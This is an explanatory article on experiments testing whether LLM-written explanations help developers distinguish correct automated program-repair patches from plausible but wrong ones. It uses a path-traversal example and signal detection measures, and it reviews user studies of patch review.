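# Do explanations help reviewers tell correct machine-generated fixes from wrong ones? The controlled experiments

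## What reviewers are asked to judge, and what an explanation adds

In automated program repair, a software tool takes a program with a known defect and proposes a patch (or fix), a change to the source code intended to remove the defect. Many current tools use large language models, which can also write a short explanation of what was wrong, what the patch changes, and why it should work. A developer then reads the patch and explanation together and accepts or rejects the patch.

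An explanation might help the developer tell correct patches from wrong ones. Or it might just make every patch more convincing, so that the developer accepts more of the correct ones and more of the wrong ones too. In either case developers accept more correct patches and may well report that they found the text useful, so the two effects can be distinguished only by how developers judge the wrong patches.

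### Why passing the tests is not enough

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), a paper on security repair, says that a tool usually receives the program, some evidence of the vulnerability (a crashing input, an exploit or a report from a code scanner) and often a set of tests. The paper describes the goal as a patch that removes the vulnerability, passes the checks and fits into the existing code.

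The tool needs a stand-in for correctness, most commonly a test suite, which is a collection of inputs with their expected outputs. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2021) describes test suites as incomplete specifications. Tests specify the program's behaviour only on the inputs they include. Researchers therefore distinguish a plausible patch, which passes all available tests, from a correct patch, which removes the defect and preserves the program's intended behaviour. A correct patch should pass every test unless a test is faulty, but passing every test doesn't establish that a patch is correct.

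An invented example makes the gap visible. A website stores uploaded files in one directory and has a small function that returns a file by name:

```python
def read_upload(name):
    path = "/srv/uploads/" + name
    return open(path).read()
```

In a file path, `..` means the directory above. A visitor who asks for `../../etc/passwd` therefore climbs out of the uploads directory and reads a system file, an attack known as path traversal. Suppose the project has two tests: a request for `report.txt` must return the report, and a request for `../../etc/passwd` must fail. The repair tool adds one line:

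```diff
 def read_upload(name):
+    name = name.replace("../", "")
     path = "/srv/uploads/" + name
     return open(path).read()
```

Both tests pass. The program now looks for `/srv/uploads/etc/passwd` when given the attack string, and that file does not exist. But the patch is plausible but wrong, because `replace` goes through the name only once and never rechecks the result. If an attacker sends `....//....//etc/passwd`, the new line deletes the `../` inside each `....//`, which leaves `../../etc/passwd`, the original attack. A correct patch would work out the full path first and refuse to open anything outside the uploads directory.

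Here is an explanation that a tool might attach to it:

> `read_upload` joined a user-supplied file name to the upload directory without checking it, so an attacker could use `../` sequences to leave that directory and read arbitrary files. The fix removes all `../` sequences before building the path, so the path always stays inside `/srv/uploads`. Ordinary file names don't contain `../`, so existing behaviour does not change.

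Most of this explanation is true, including the diagnosis and the remark about ordinary file names. But the claim that the path always stays inside the directory is false, and the verdict depends on it. A reviewer who had never heard of path traversal now knows what the danger is and could try to think of a name that gets past the new line. But because the explanation already contains an answer, a reviewer in a hurry can skip that step.

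Real cases can be just as hard to spot. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function builds a list of values between two endpoints. A faulty type check sent some mixed inputs to code that expected strings, and the program crashed. The machine-generated patch made the function stop with an error message at that point if either endpoint was not a string. This removed the crash, and the existing tests passed. PHP's developers had instead repaired the type check, so that a call with the number 9.9 and the string "0" returned ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9, and they wrote a new test that expects this list. A security patch can therefore be wrong because it leaves the hole open, as the invented one does, or because it closes the hole but breaks the function, as the PHP one does.

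How often this happens depends on the defects and the tests. Yu and colleagues ran three repair systems on 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects, and over 40% of the patches that passed the basic tests failed the tests that developers had written alongside their own fix. Some of those patches may still be safe, since developers' tests can also encode a preferred strategy or convention. The estimate is lower for ordinary software issues. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. They inspected a sample of 77 suspicious patches by hand and estimated by extrapolation that about 11% of all plausible patches were wrong.

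### The reviewer as the last check

More automatic checking helps, but in practice a person still makes the final check. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers still validated the submitted patches by hand afterwards, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes one system for the task. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, reports that 20 of 53 patches from one comparison system and 26 of 57 from another passed every automatic check but had faults that only manual review caught.

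Companies that ship such tools divide the work similarly. In October 2025, Google DeepMind presented its repair agent in Popa and Flynn's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025), which says that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to an open-source project. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes the newest version of the company's repair feature, which explores the codebase, proposes a fix and reruns the original security scan before opening a pull request (a formal proposal to change the code) for the developer to review. GitHub's *What is an Application Card?* warns users of the feature that a fix may address only part of a vulnerability and that the system does not understand what the programmer intended.

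The reviewer's job is hard to hand over because intended behaviour is often not written down. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes how an expert reviewer reconstructs the root cause from the crash report and the behaviour of the attack input, then judges whether the patch repairs that cause or merely guards the place where the program crashed. The paper calls this judgment usually reliable but labour-intensive.

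Reviewing a patch takes work partly because the changed lines may not show whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues examined one such patch for sympy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, sympy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when asked to create ordinary points. The tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which removed the valid errors along with the false ones. The developers corrected the check itself. To see why one patch is right and the other wrong, a reviewer has to look up two functions defined elsewhere in the library and discover that one of them gives a misleading result when evaluation is off. A good explanation could have stated that fact in a sentence, but a bad one could have presented skipping the check as the solution while still describing the code accurately.

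### Kinds of explanation

"Explanation" covers several sorts of text in the experiments, and they give the reviewer different things to work with.

The simplest kind of explanation is a summary of the change. For the invented patch, it might read "remove directory traversal sequences from the file name", with or without the reasons given in the longer version above. Much the same content can appear as a code comment directly above the new line. Reviewers are already looking there, but they can find it hard to tell such a comment apart from the program's ordinary documentation.

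A debugging trace records how the tool arrived at its patch. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) presents AutoSD, a tool in which a language model forms a hypothesis about the bug, proposes an experiment and receives the result from a debugger, a program that can pause and inspect other programs. For the uploads function, the trace might record that the tool ran the attack string, found that the path left the directory and concluded that the name needed cleaning. Unlike a summary, the trace contains observations from a running program, but these cover only the inputs the tool tried, which may not include the string that defeats the patch.

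Two AutoSD cases show how much a trace's value can vary. In one, a correct patch added a call that converts text to lower case, which can look arbitrary until the reader learns why it is needed. In the other, the patch was plausible but wrong, and its explanation had little connection to it. An attentive reader might take that mismatch as a warning. A reader of the uploads patch would get no such warning, because its explanation fits it well.

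Reasons for a verdict are different because they come from a review of the patch and can support either accepting or rejecting it. GitHub says its Copilot code review, for instance, reads a proposed change and produces comments and suggested edits. A reviewing model given the uploads patch might write that `replace` makes a single pass, so `....//` becomes `../`. That is a reason to reject the patch, and a reader can check it in a minute.

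A fix explanation, by contrast, is normally an argument for accepting the fix, because the same model writes both. GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* (2024) describes a single request to a language model, which first writes instructions for fixing the vulnerability in ordinary language and then writes the code edits. The developer sees the explanation before the changed lines. GitHub's current documentation, *About autofix for code scanning*, still names one model as the source of both the fix and its explanation. If that model has misunderstood the defect, the misunderstanding will tend to appear in both the code and the explanation, so their agreement is poor evidence that the patch is correct.

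A one-sided explanation can still be informative if it makes claims the reviewer can check, and a reviewer who knows that it always favours the patch can discount it. Whether fix explanations mislead people in practice depends on how much reviewers check and discount them, which is an empirical question.

### The basic experiment

To test whether explanations help, experimenters show reviewers the same patches with and without an explanation. Some of the patches are correct and some are wrong. The wrong ones should be plausible, since a patch that fails its tests would seldom reach a reviewer. The experimenters establish the ground truth by judging each patch themselves, usually by comparing it with the developers' fix and running further tests. This also takes judgment. Wang and colleagues found that a patch could behave differently from the developers' patch without being wrong, so they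 had to consult the issue description and the surrounding code to decide.

The experimenters then randomly assign reviewers to judge the uploads patch either with its explanation or from the changed lines alone, so that skill and experience should balance out between the groups. Alternatively, every reviewer judges some patches with explanations and others without, and the experimenters vary which patches have explanations so that each patch appears both ways. A reviewer should not judge the same patch twice, because the first verdict would influence the second.

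An experiment on explanations has to ask reviewers whether a patch is correct, or at least record that judgement separately from others, such as whether they would merge it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 machine-generated patches, without varying any explanation. For each patch, the maintainers recorded whether they would accept it, their main reason if not, how long the review took and how confident they were. They also judged a sample of human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. Merge decisions evidently depend on style and taste as well as correctness.

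Scoring the answers against the ground truth gives two acceptance rates for each condition, one for correct patches and one for wrong patches. If explanations help reviewers tell correct patches from wrong ones, the gap between the rates should widen, but if they only make reviewers more willing to accept, both rates should rise together. The technical term for how well a reviewer separates correct from wrong patches is discrimination, and the term for a general willingness to accept patches is acceptance bias.

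Some similar studies address different questions. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of having patches at all. They asked two groups of developers to repair defects in C programs and gave one group five generated patches to choose from. Surveys record what people want. When Noller and colleagues asked 103 practitioners what further evidence would help them choose a patch with confidence, the most frequent suggestion was a summary of the fix and its root cause, though only ten people made it. Wanting explanations doesn't show whether they help or only reassure.

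Few experiments make the full comparison on program patches, probably in part because they take a lot of work to set up. Each one needs people who can read unfamiliar code, wrong patches that pass a test suite, and a correctness label worked out by hand for every patch.

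## Telling better judgment from readier acceptance

Experimenters can get most of what they need from the acceptance rates for correct and wrong patches. These rates also determine the rejection rates, since a reviewer who accepts 70% of the correct patches rejects the other 30%.

Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong patches from the rate for correct ones gives a rough first measure of a reviewer's skill, but the difference also changes when reviewers become readier to accept patches without getting better at telling them apart. Psychologists had the same problem in studies of perception, where a person who says yes on every trial is credited with detecting every faint tone. They developed signal detection theory to deal with it, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out the usual formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

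### Calculating d' and c

The theory assumes that each patch gives the reviewer an impression of how convincing it is. Correct patches are more convincing on average, but the impressions vary because some correct patches look arbitrary and some wrong ones look tidy. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for correct patches further to the right. The reviewer accepts every patch above some cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and acceptance bias is the position of the cut-off.

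Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but both quantities can be calculated from the acceptance rates. Each rate is first converted to a number called z, which is the position on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. The z of 84% is about 1, the z of 50% is 0 and the z of 16% is about −1. Percentages near the ends are harder to shift, so the same rise in percentage points adds more to z there. Raising an acceptance rate from 85% to 95% adds 0.61, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.25.

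The two measures are then:

d' = z(correct-patch acceptance rate) − z(wrong-patch acceptance rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(correct-patch acceptance rate) + z(wrong-patch acceptance rate)]

A reviewer with a d' of 0 accepts wrong patches as often as correct ones, and a higher d' means the reviewer is better at telling them apart. The criterion c is 0 when the cut-off lies halfway between the two peaks, negative when the reviewer leans towards accepting, and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

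Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs, so in their terms a hit would be catching a wrong patch rather than accepting a correct one. This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so it helps to check which definition each study uses before comparing them.

In an invented example, reviewers without explanations accept 70% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones. The z values are 0.524 and −0.253, so d' is 0.78 and c is −0.14. Explanation type A raises the acceptance rates to 85% and 60%, and type B changes them to 85% and 25%.

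| Condition | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | d' | c | Accuracy if half are correct | Accuracy if two thirds are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 65% | 66.7% |
| Explanation A | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 | 62.5% | 70% |
| Explanation B | 85% | 25% | 1.71 | −0.18 | 80% | 81.7% |

Explanation A makes reviewers more willing to accept patches but no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Explanation B more than doubles d' and barely changes c. Reviewers accept 85% of correct patches with either explanation, so that rate alone doesn't show the difference between them. Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong patches from the rate for correct ones is also misleading. Under A, this gap shrinks from 30 to 25 points, which wrongly suggests that A made reviewers worse at telling patches apart.

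A lower c does not show why reviewers accept more patches. The explanation may persuade them to lower their standards, or it may leave their standards unchanged but make every patch, good or bad, look more convincing by the same amount. Acceptance rates would be the same in either case.

A change in response bias (c) calls for a different remedy than a change in sensitivity (d'). Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies that work for it would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults. Similarly, a warning to be stricter might undo the effect of explanation A, but it would not help reviewers tell which patches are wrong.

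d' is independent of acceptance bias only if reviewers' impressions of correct and wrong patches both follow normal distributions of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect, and it could easily fail for patches. If the wrong ones range from obvious blunders to near misses, reviewers' impressions of them may vary more than their impressions of the correct ones. Researchers can test this with ratings on a scale, but not with plain accept-or-reject answers.

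One partial check is A', a measure of discrimination that does not assume normal curves and usually runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies it to explanations in recommender systems. For the invented reviewers, A' is 0.73 without explanations, 0.73 with A and 0.88 with B, which agrees with d'. A' also has critics, so the agreement is reassuring but not decisive.

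d' also cannot be calculated directly when a reviewer accepts all or none of the correct patches, or all or none of the wrong ones, because the z of 100% or 0% is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of patches accepted and 1 to the number seen. Four acceptances out of four then become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, with a z of 1.28. Twenty out of twenty become 97.6%, with a z of 1.98. A longer perfect record should reasonably count for more, but when a reviewer judges only a few patches, d' depends heavily on the correction.

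### Accuracy depends on the mix of patches

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is easier to understand than d', and experimenters often report it. But it depends on how many of the patches are correct:

accuracy = share correct × correct-patch acceptance rate + share wrong × (1 − wrong-patch acceptance rate)

If two thirds of the patches are correct, explanation A raises reviewers' accuracy from 66.7% to 70%. If half are correct, the same explanation lowers accuracy from 65% to 62.5%, even though the reviewers and their habits are the same. A appears to help when more than about 57% of the patches are correct and to harm when fewer are, so the experimenters' choice of patches can determine the result in advance.

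When two thirds of the patches are correct, a reviewer who accepts all of them unread would score 66.7%, the same as the careful reviewers who work without explanations. Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of plausible patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. With that mix, a reviewer who accepts everything would be right 89% of the time, while reviewers with explanation B would be right only about 84% of the time, even though they would reject three quarters of the wrong patches.

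If most patches are correct and both kinds of error are equally bad, though, a reviewer with limited discrimination should lean towards accepting. For a d' of 0.78, the most accurate cut-off (c) is 0 when half the patches are correct and about −0.89 when two thirds are. Explanation A moves reviewers towards the best cut-off in the second case and away from it in the first. In security work the errors are probably not equally bad, since merging a fix that leaves the hole open is usually worse than sending back a good one, so the cut-off should be stricter than the most accurate one.

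In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the same two measures to people who received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. They analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets. When people's first answer disagreed with the AI, they switched to its advice 34% of the time when it was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so these people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and were also reluctant to follow it. For the hotel reviews, this reluctance lowered their accuracy, because the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own only 51%.

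Four of the datasets also had versions in which the AI explained its answer, with 16 kinds of explanation condition in all. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how the explanations affected d' or c. None of the tasks involved code, and explanations such as highlighted words are very different from an argument for a patch. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that explanations work like B, or even like A.

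### When the reviewer answers "unsure"

Outside experiments, reviewers who are unsure about a patch can ask a colleague or leave it for later instead of accepting or rejecting it. But the formulas have only two categories, so how experimenters classify "unsure" answers can change the finding.

In another invented experiment, reviewers judge 100 correct and 100 wrong patches. Without explanations, they accept 56 of the correct patches, reject 24 and answer "unsure" on 20. Of the wrong patches, they accept 32, reject 48 and answer "unsure" on 20. With explanations, they accept every patch they had been unsure about and keep all their other answers the same.

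| Treatment of "unsure" | d', without → with | c, without → with | Accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.78 → 0.66 | −0.14 → −0.38 | 65% → 62% |
| Count it as a rejection | 0.62 → 0.66 | +0.16 → −0.38 | 62% → 62% |
| Count it as an acceptance | 0.66 → 0.66 | −0.38 → −0.38 | 62% → 62% |

Leaving out the "unsure" answers makes the explanation appear to worsen reviewers' ability to tell correct fixes from wrong ones, because reviewers without it could drop the cases they found hard. Counting those answers as acceptances hides the effect completely. Counting them as errors makes accuracy rise from 52% to 62%, which looks like a clear success even though the explanation only reduced reviewers' doubts.

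The best approach is to report all three shares and treat "unsure" as the middle of a scale. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that each boundary on a rating scale yields its own pair of rates. Without the explanation, the strict boundary (accept against everything else) gives 56% and 32%, and the lenient one (reject against everything else) gives 76% and 52%. With the explanation, the reviewers' rates exactly match the lenient pair. They have moved to a cut-off already available to them and show no sign of telling correct patches from wrong ones any better. If the concern is only which patches enter the codebase, counting "unsure" as non-acceptance is also defensible, provided the experimenters choose that rule in advance.

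Researchers have handled the middle answer in different ways. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a teammate was an AI or a human, or answered "not sure". The researchers reported the "not sure" answers separately and assigned them to neither side when calculating d'. In one dataset on fake videos that Berger and colleagues reused, the analysts randomly assigned answers at the exact midpoint of the scale to one side or the other. Random assignment adds no information about the patch, so in the invented experiment it would lower d' to about 0.61 for the reviewers without explanations.

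Machine text is likely to reduce the number of unsure answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and let them decline to answer. The researchers picked questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, with 314 participants, people declined 36% of the time without access to AI and 6% with it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When the advice appeared automatically, as an explanation beside a patch does, the share fell from 35% to 1%. The effect may differ in code review, since these participants answered film trivia and received whole answers rather than reasons for a fix. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments also can't measure how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice. But if an analysis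 mishandled the unsure answers, an effect of this size would obscure most differences in d'.

### Reading time together with accuracy

Explanations might also save time, which would be useful if the reviews were no worse. But people can nearly always go faster by accepting more errors. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* (2020) describes this speed–accuracy trade-off and warns against measuring ability by speed or accuracy alone.

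If explanation A cut the average review from six minutes to four, reviewers would save six hours and 40 minutes over 100 correct and 100 wrong patches. They would also accept 15 more correct patches and 20 more wrong ones. Since d' is unchanged, they would be telling correct patches from wrong ones just as well in less time, which is a real gain. Whether it is worth having depends on how much harm the extra wrong patches do and whether reviewers could return to their earlier cut-off without losing the time saved.

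A single combined score can hide this. If half the patches are correct, dividing average time by accuracy gives 9.2 minutes per correct verdict without the explanation and 6.4 with it. That looks like a large improvement, but accuracy has fallen. According to *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* (2018), a combined score can be useful only when speed and accuracy both improve or both worsen, which is not the case here.

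Reporting review time separately for correct and wrong patches helps. If explanations lead reviewers to spend less time on wrong patches and accept more of them, the reviewers most likely stopped looking before they reached the flaw. If they spend less time on wrong patches but reject more of them, the explanations probably pointed them to the flaw. Slower reviews are also ambiguous, because the explanation itself takes time to read.

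### Does confidence track correctness?

A reviewer's confidence is useful if it is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, because a team can then send the doubtful cases to someone else. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right from their general tendency to feel confident. This is similar to the distinction between d' and c, but it applies to how reviewers judge their own verdicts instead of how they judge the patches.

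The simplest check is to tabulate right and wrong verdicts by high and low confidence. Suppose reviewers give 200 verdicts in each condition, on an even mix of correct and wrong patches. Without explanations, they are right 130 times and feel sure in 78 of those cases (60%), and they are wrong 70 times and feel sure in 21 (30%). With explanation A, they are right 125 times and feel sure in 100 of those cases (80%), and they are wrong 75 times and feel sure in 60 (also 80%). They feel sure much more often with the explanation, but their confidence no longer helps distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. When reviewers feel sure, they are right 79% of the time without the explanation and 62.5% of the time with it, the same as their overall accuracy with the explanation.

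If reviewers rate their confidence on a numerical scale, the same check can be done by comparing their average confidence when right with their average when wrong. An average over all verdicts isn't enough, because it can rise while accuracy falls. In the one experiment where Marcoccia and colleagues asked for confidence, access to AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 among people who had no money at stake, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Among people with AI access who were paid for correct answers and fined for wrong ones, confidence was almost as high, at 73.5.

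Fleming and Lau warn against putting the 60% and 30% into the formula for d', because its bell-curve assumptions fail for confidence in one's own answers. They prefer meta-d', which estimates how much of the information behind a reviewer's verdicts is also reflected in their confidence ratings. Meta-d' divided by d' is 1 for an ideal reviewer, and a value of 0.7 means that 30% of the information is missing from the confidence ratings.

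The division matters because reviewers who are better at telling correct patches from wrong ones will normally also show a wider confidence gap. An explanation like B could therefore appear to improve reviewers' self-knowledge when it has only made the patches easier to judge. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures, including the simple difference in averages, and found that many depended strongly on task performance. He also found that the measures were much less precise with 50 judgments per person than with 400. Few people will review even 50 unfamiliar patches in one sitting, so experiments on patches can compare the confidence of groups but reveal little about individual reviewers.

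### Trust and helpfulness ratings

Many studies end with a questionnaire that asks whether participants trusted the tool or found its explanations helpful. The answers help predict whether developers will adopt a tool, and they may reflect real benefits, such as learning what path traversal is. But reviewers usually don't know which of their verdicts were right when they answer, so someone who quickly and confidently accepted the faulty uploads patch has good reason to call its explanation helpful.

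Ratings can also understate how much an explanation helped. A reviewer who rejects a patch after noticing a mismatch like the one in AutoSD's wrong patch may still rate the explanation as poor. Experimenters should therefore split the ratings by whether the patch was correct. If reviewers accept wrong patches and rate the explanations as very helpful, that is a sign of overreliance.

Perceived trust has the same limitation. A reviewer can report distrust and still accept nearly every fix, or report trust and still check each line. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in psychology. It compares people's reports of how well they monitor their own thinking with their confidence ratings during perceptual and reasoning tasks, and concludes that the reports are often false. A questionnaire can supplement the two acceptance rates, but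 a study with only a questionnaire cannot distinguish explanation A from explanation B.

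## How well reviewers judge machine patches without an explanation

Reviewers can sometimes judge a patch correctly from the code alone, so an explanation helps only if it improves on that baseline. In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) measured the baseline by asking 72 master's students in Amsterdam to review patches for seven real vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. One vulnerability was a path traversal like the one in the uploads function. Others let an attacker put the program in an endless loop or run a script in another visitor's browser.

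### Verdicts from the code alone

The students had 90 minutes of training on common vulnerabilities and, a week later, an introduction to repair tools. They then worked in a supervised three-hour lab session. For each vulnerability, a plug-in for their code editor marked the vulnerable line and listed four or five candidate patches, each from a different repair tool and none with an explanation. The students knew that every patch had passed the tests, so they had to judge the patches by their code. They rated each patch correct, partially correct or wrong. They also had to adopt one patch per vulnerability, even for the three vulnerabilities that had no correct patch.

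Experts analysed the 34 patches by hand to establish the ground truth. Seven were correct and 17 were wrong. The other ten were partially correct, meaning that they removed the vulnerability but might break something else, as the PHP patch did, so a careful maintainer would reject them too.

On average, the students recognised 43.33% of the wrong patches as wrong and 24.32% of the correct patches as correct. They called 10.89% of the wrong patches correct. The paper also prints how many students gave each verdict on each patch. Averaged over the vulnerabilities, those counts reproduce the second and third figures but put the first at about 64%, so the published 43.33% may be a slip. The counts also fill in the rest of the picture:

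| Ground truth | Students said correct | Students said partially correct | Students said wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (7 patches) | 24% | 25% | 51% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 7% | 19% | 74% |
| Wrong (17 patches) | 11% | 25% | 64% |

Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones, and that code review is therefore an effective filter. The difference is statistically clear, but it mostly reflects how readily the students rejected patches, including half of the correct ones. A reviewer who rejected every patch without reading it would produce an even larger difference, identifying all of the wrong patches and none of the correct ones.

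The two acceptance rates give a fairer measure. Rates of 24.32% and 10.89% give a d' of about 0.54 and a c of about +0.96. These values are approximate, calculated from pooled averages, and do not come from the paper. Pooling students with different cut-offs usually lowers d' slightly. The calculation also counts the answer "partially correct" as not accepting the patch. d' would be about 0.34 if that answer counted as acceptance, or about 0.67 if the partially correct patches were grouped with the wrong ones.

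All of these values are low. On an even mix of correct and wrong patches, a reviewer with a d' of 0.54 and a neutral cut-off would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The students' strictness suited the patches they saw, since only seven of the 34 were correct. Counting only fully correct patches as correct, their verdicts were right 77% of the time, but rejecting every patch would have been right 79% of the time.

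Reviewers' d' is low enough that an explanation could raise it substantially. But because these reviewers are so cautious, an explanation like A, which only makes people more willing to accept patches, would also improve accuracy wherever most patches are correct.

### What the students went by

The students' accuracy varied widely between patches. They called one correct patch correct 40% of the time and another only about 5% of the time. Their written comments suggest that one reason was disagreement over patches that remove code. Three of the five patches for an endless loop in a file-compression library were correct, and they worked by removing code that served no purpose. One student saw that the code was useless and approved. Another objected that these patches "just remove parts of the code", which did not seem like a good idea to that student. Neither could settle the matter by running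 the tests.

The adoption choices followed a similar pattern. For the four vulnerabilities with at least one correct patch, the students adopted a correct one 51% of the time, compared with 36% for picking at random. Their whole advantage came from two of the four, and they did about as well as chance on the others, including the endless loop.

The order of the patches may also have mattered. Papotti and colleagues estimated how often students would adopt the patch in each position if they chose by quality, and their actual choices differed significantly from the estimate. The researchers suggest that students favoured patches near the top of the list, but the evidence for that is thin. The first three positions together received 362 adoptions, compared with an estimate of 357. The main difference was that students chose the second patch more often than expected and the first less often.

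These results come from newcomers. Most of the students had used Java, but 58% had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, and none maintained the projects. The researchers cite earlier work in which students and professionals performed similarly when both used a new technique for the first time. This gives some reassurance that the results apply to professionals who are new to a tool, but less that they apply to maintainers who know the code. A maintainer who knows why a loop exists has information these students lacked, and would probably start from a higher d'.

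### What happens when reviewers learn which tool made the patch

During the first phase, the students believed that all the patches came from general-purpose repair tools. One of the seven tools, SeqTrans, actually specialises in security and learns its repairs from past vulnerability fixes. Even before they knew this, the students adopted its patches more often than those of any other tool, in 36% of all choices, although only one of its seven patches was correct. The researchers suspect that its patches contain patterns that look like typical security fixes. If so, the students were partly judging whether a patch resembled a good one, which can mislead reviewers when a tool imitates past fixes.

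In the second phase, the researchers told one group truthfully which patches came from a security tool. They told the other group that patches from a general-purpose tool came from the security tool. The students could then keep or change their choices. Adoption of the patches labeled as coming from the security tool rose significantly in both groups, whether or not the patches were correct.

Many of the switches did not improve the reviewer's choice. In the group with the true label, reviewers switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. Papotti and colleagues argue that a second look at the code should have improved the choices, so it cannot explain the pattern. They attribute the pattern to authority bias, a term from medicine for people's tendency to believe and obey authority figures.

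This result is partly due to the low quality of SeqTrans's patches. Only one of the seven was correct, so anyone who followed the true label ended up with a wrong patch for the other six vulnerabilities. Deferring to a specialist tool can be reasonable, particularly for students who had never looked for a vulnerability before, and with a better tool the same habit would have improved their choices. The counts show that the label influenced people's choices without helping them tell the correct patch from the wrong ones.

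It is also unclear how much of the switching the label caused, because no group reviewed the patches again without new information. Some students would probably have changed their minds anyway, and others may have guessed that the researchers expected them to react. The label most likely had some effect, though, because the switches were concentrated on the labelled patches, while ordinary second thoughts should have been spread across the candidates. The study also couldn't establish whether true and false labels work equally well. Students with the false label made a somewhat larger share of the switches they could have made, but many in both groups made none, and the statistical test was inconclusive.

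People may not notice this influence. In Noller and colleagues' survey, only nine of the 103 practitioners mentioned a tool's reputation as a reason to trust its patches. The students in Amsterdam were a different population, but their choices suggest that such answers predict behaviour poorly.

A label, such as the name of a security product or a credit to a human or machine author, contains no information about whether a patch works. Explanations usually come with a label, and other experiments have combined author credits with code comments. If reviewers accept more patches when both are present, the wording of the explanation may have had little to do with it. The second phase doesn't show whether the label changed d' or c, because the students chose one patch from a list and the researchers compared those choices rather than new judgments of every patch.

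### Repairing code with a machine patch at hand

Three other experiments gave people machine patches while they repaired the code themselves, which is a different task from judging patches. Someone who has to produce a fix can ignore the suggested patch, edit it, or use it only to find the right place in the code, so they may submit a correct fix without ever deciding whether the suggestion was correct. They may also submit a wrong fix despite distrusting the suggestion, because time is running out and they have nothing better, whereas a reviewer can reject a patch without supplying another.

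These experiments therefore don't yield the two acceptance rates. But they do show what a wrong patch can do to a person's own work.

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues gave 95 people five real Java bugs to fix. The participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from a crowdsourcing site. For each bug, each participant received either the name of the faulty method, a high-quality machine patch or a low-quality one. Of the patches participants submitted, 48% were correct when they had only the method name, 71% when they had a high-quality patch and 33% when they had a low-quality one.

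The improvement with high-quality patches was statistically significant, but the decline with low-quality ones was just short of significance (p = 0.09). High-quality patches helped most on the hardest bug, where 70% of submissions were correct with one and none were correct without one. Average times were similar, ranging from 14.7 to 17.3 minutes.

Tao and colleagues took their "quality" ratings from an earlier survey in which developers and students ranked patches by acceptability, not correctness. According to Cambronero and colleagues, the high-quality patch fixed the defect for only three of the five bugs. The comparison shows that patches people like lead to better repairs than patches they dislike, but it doesn't show how people cope with a wrong patch that looks good.

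Cambronero and colleagues gave participants a harder choice. They had 12 MIT doctoral students work on two bugs each. Half the students received no patches but were shown the exact faulty line. The other half could choose from five patches for each bug, all of which changed that line and passed the tests. The students did not know that exactly one of the five was correct. The group with patches produced about as many correct repairs as the other group and took about as long.

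The group with patches submitted 12 repairs. Seven of these were supplied patches left unchanged, and most of those seven were wrong. On average, participants spent only 21% of their time looking at the patches, and most of the rest trying to understand the program. They spent just 3% of their time on the patches that removed a whole branch of the code, although one of these was the correct fix for its bug. The students in Amsterdam also disliked deletions. With 12 people and two bugs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so its account of how people worked is more useful than its null result.

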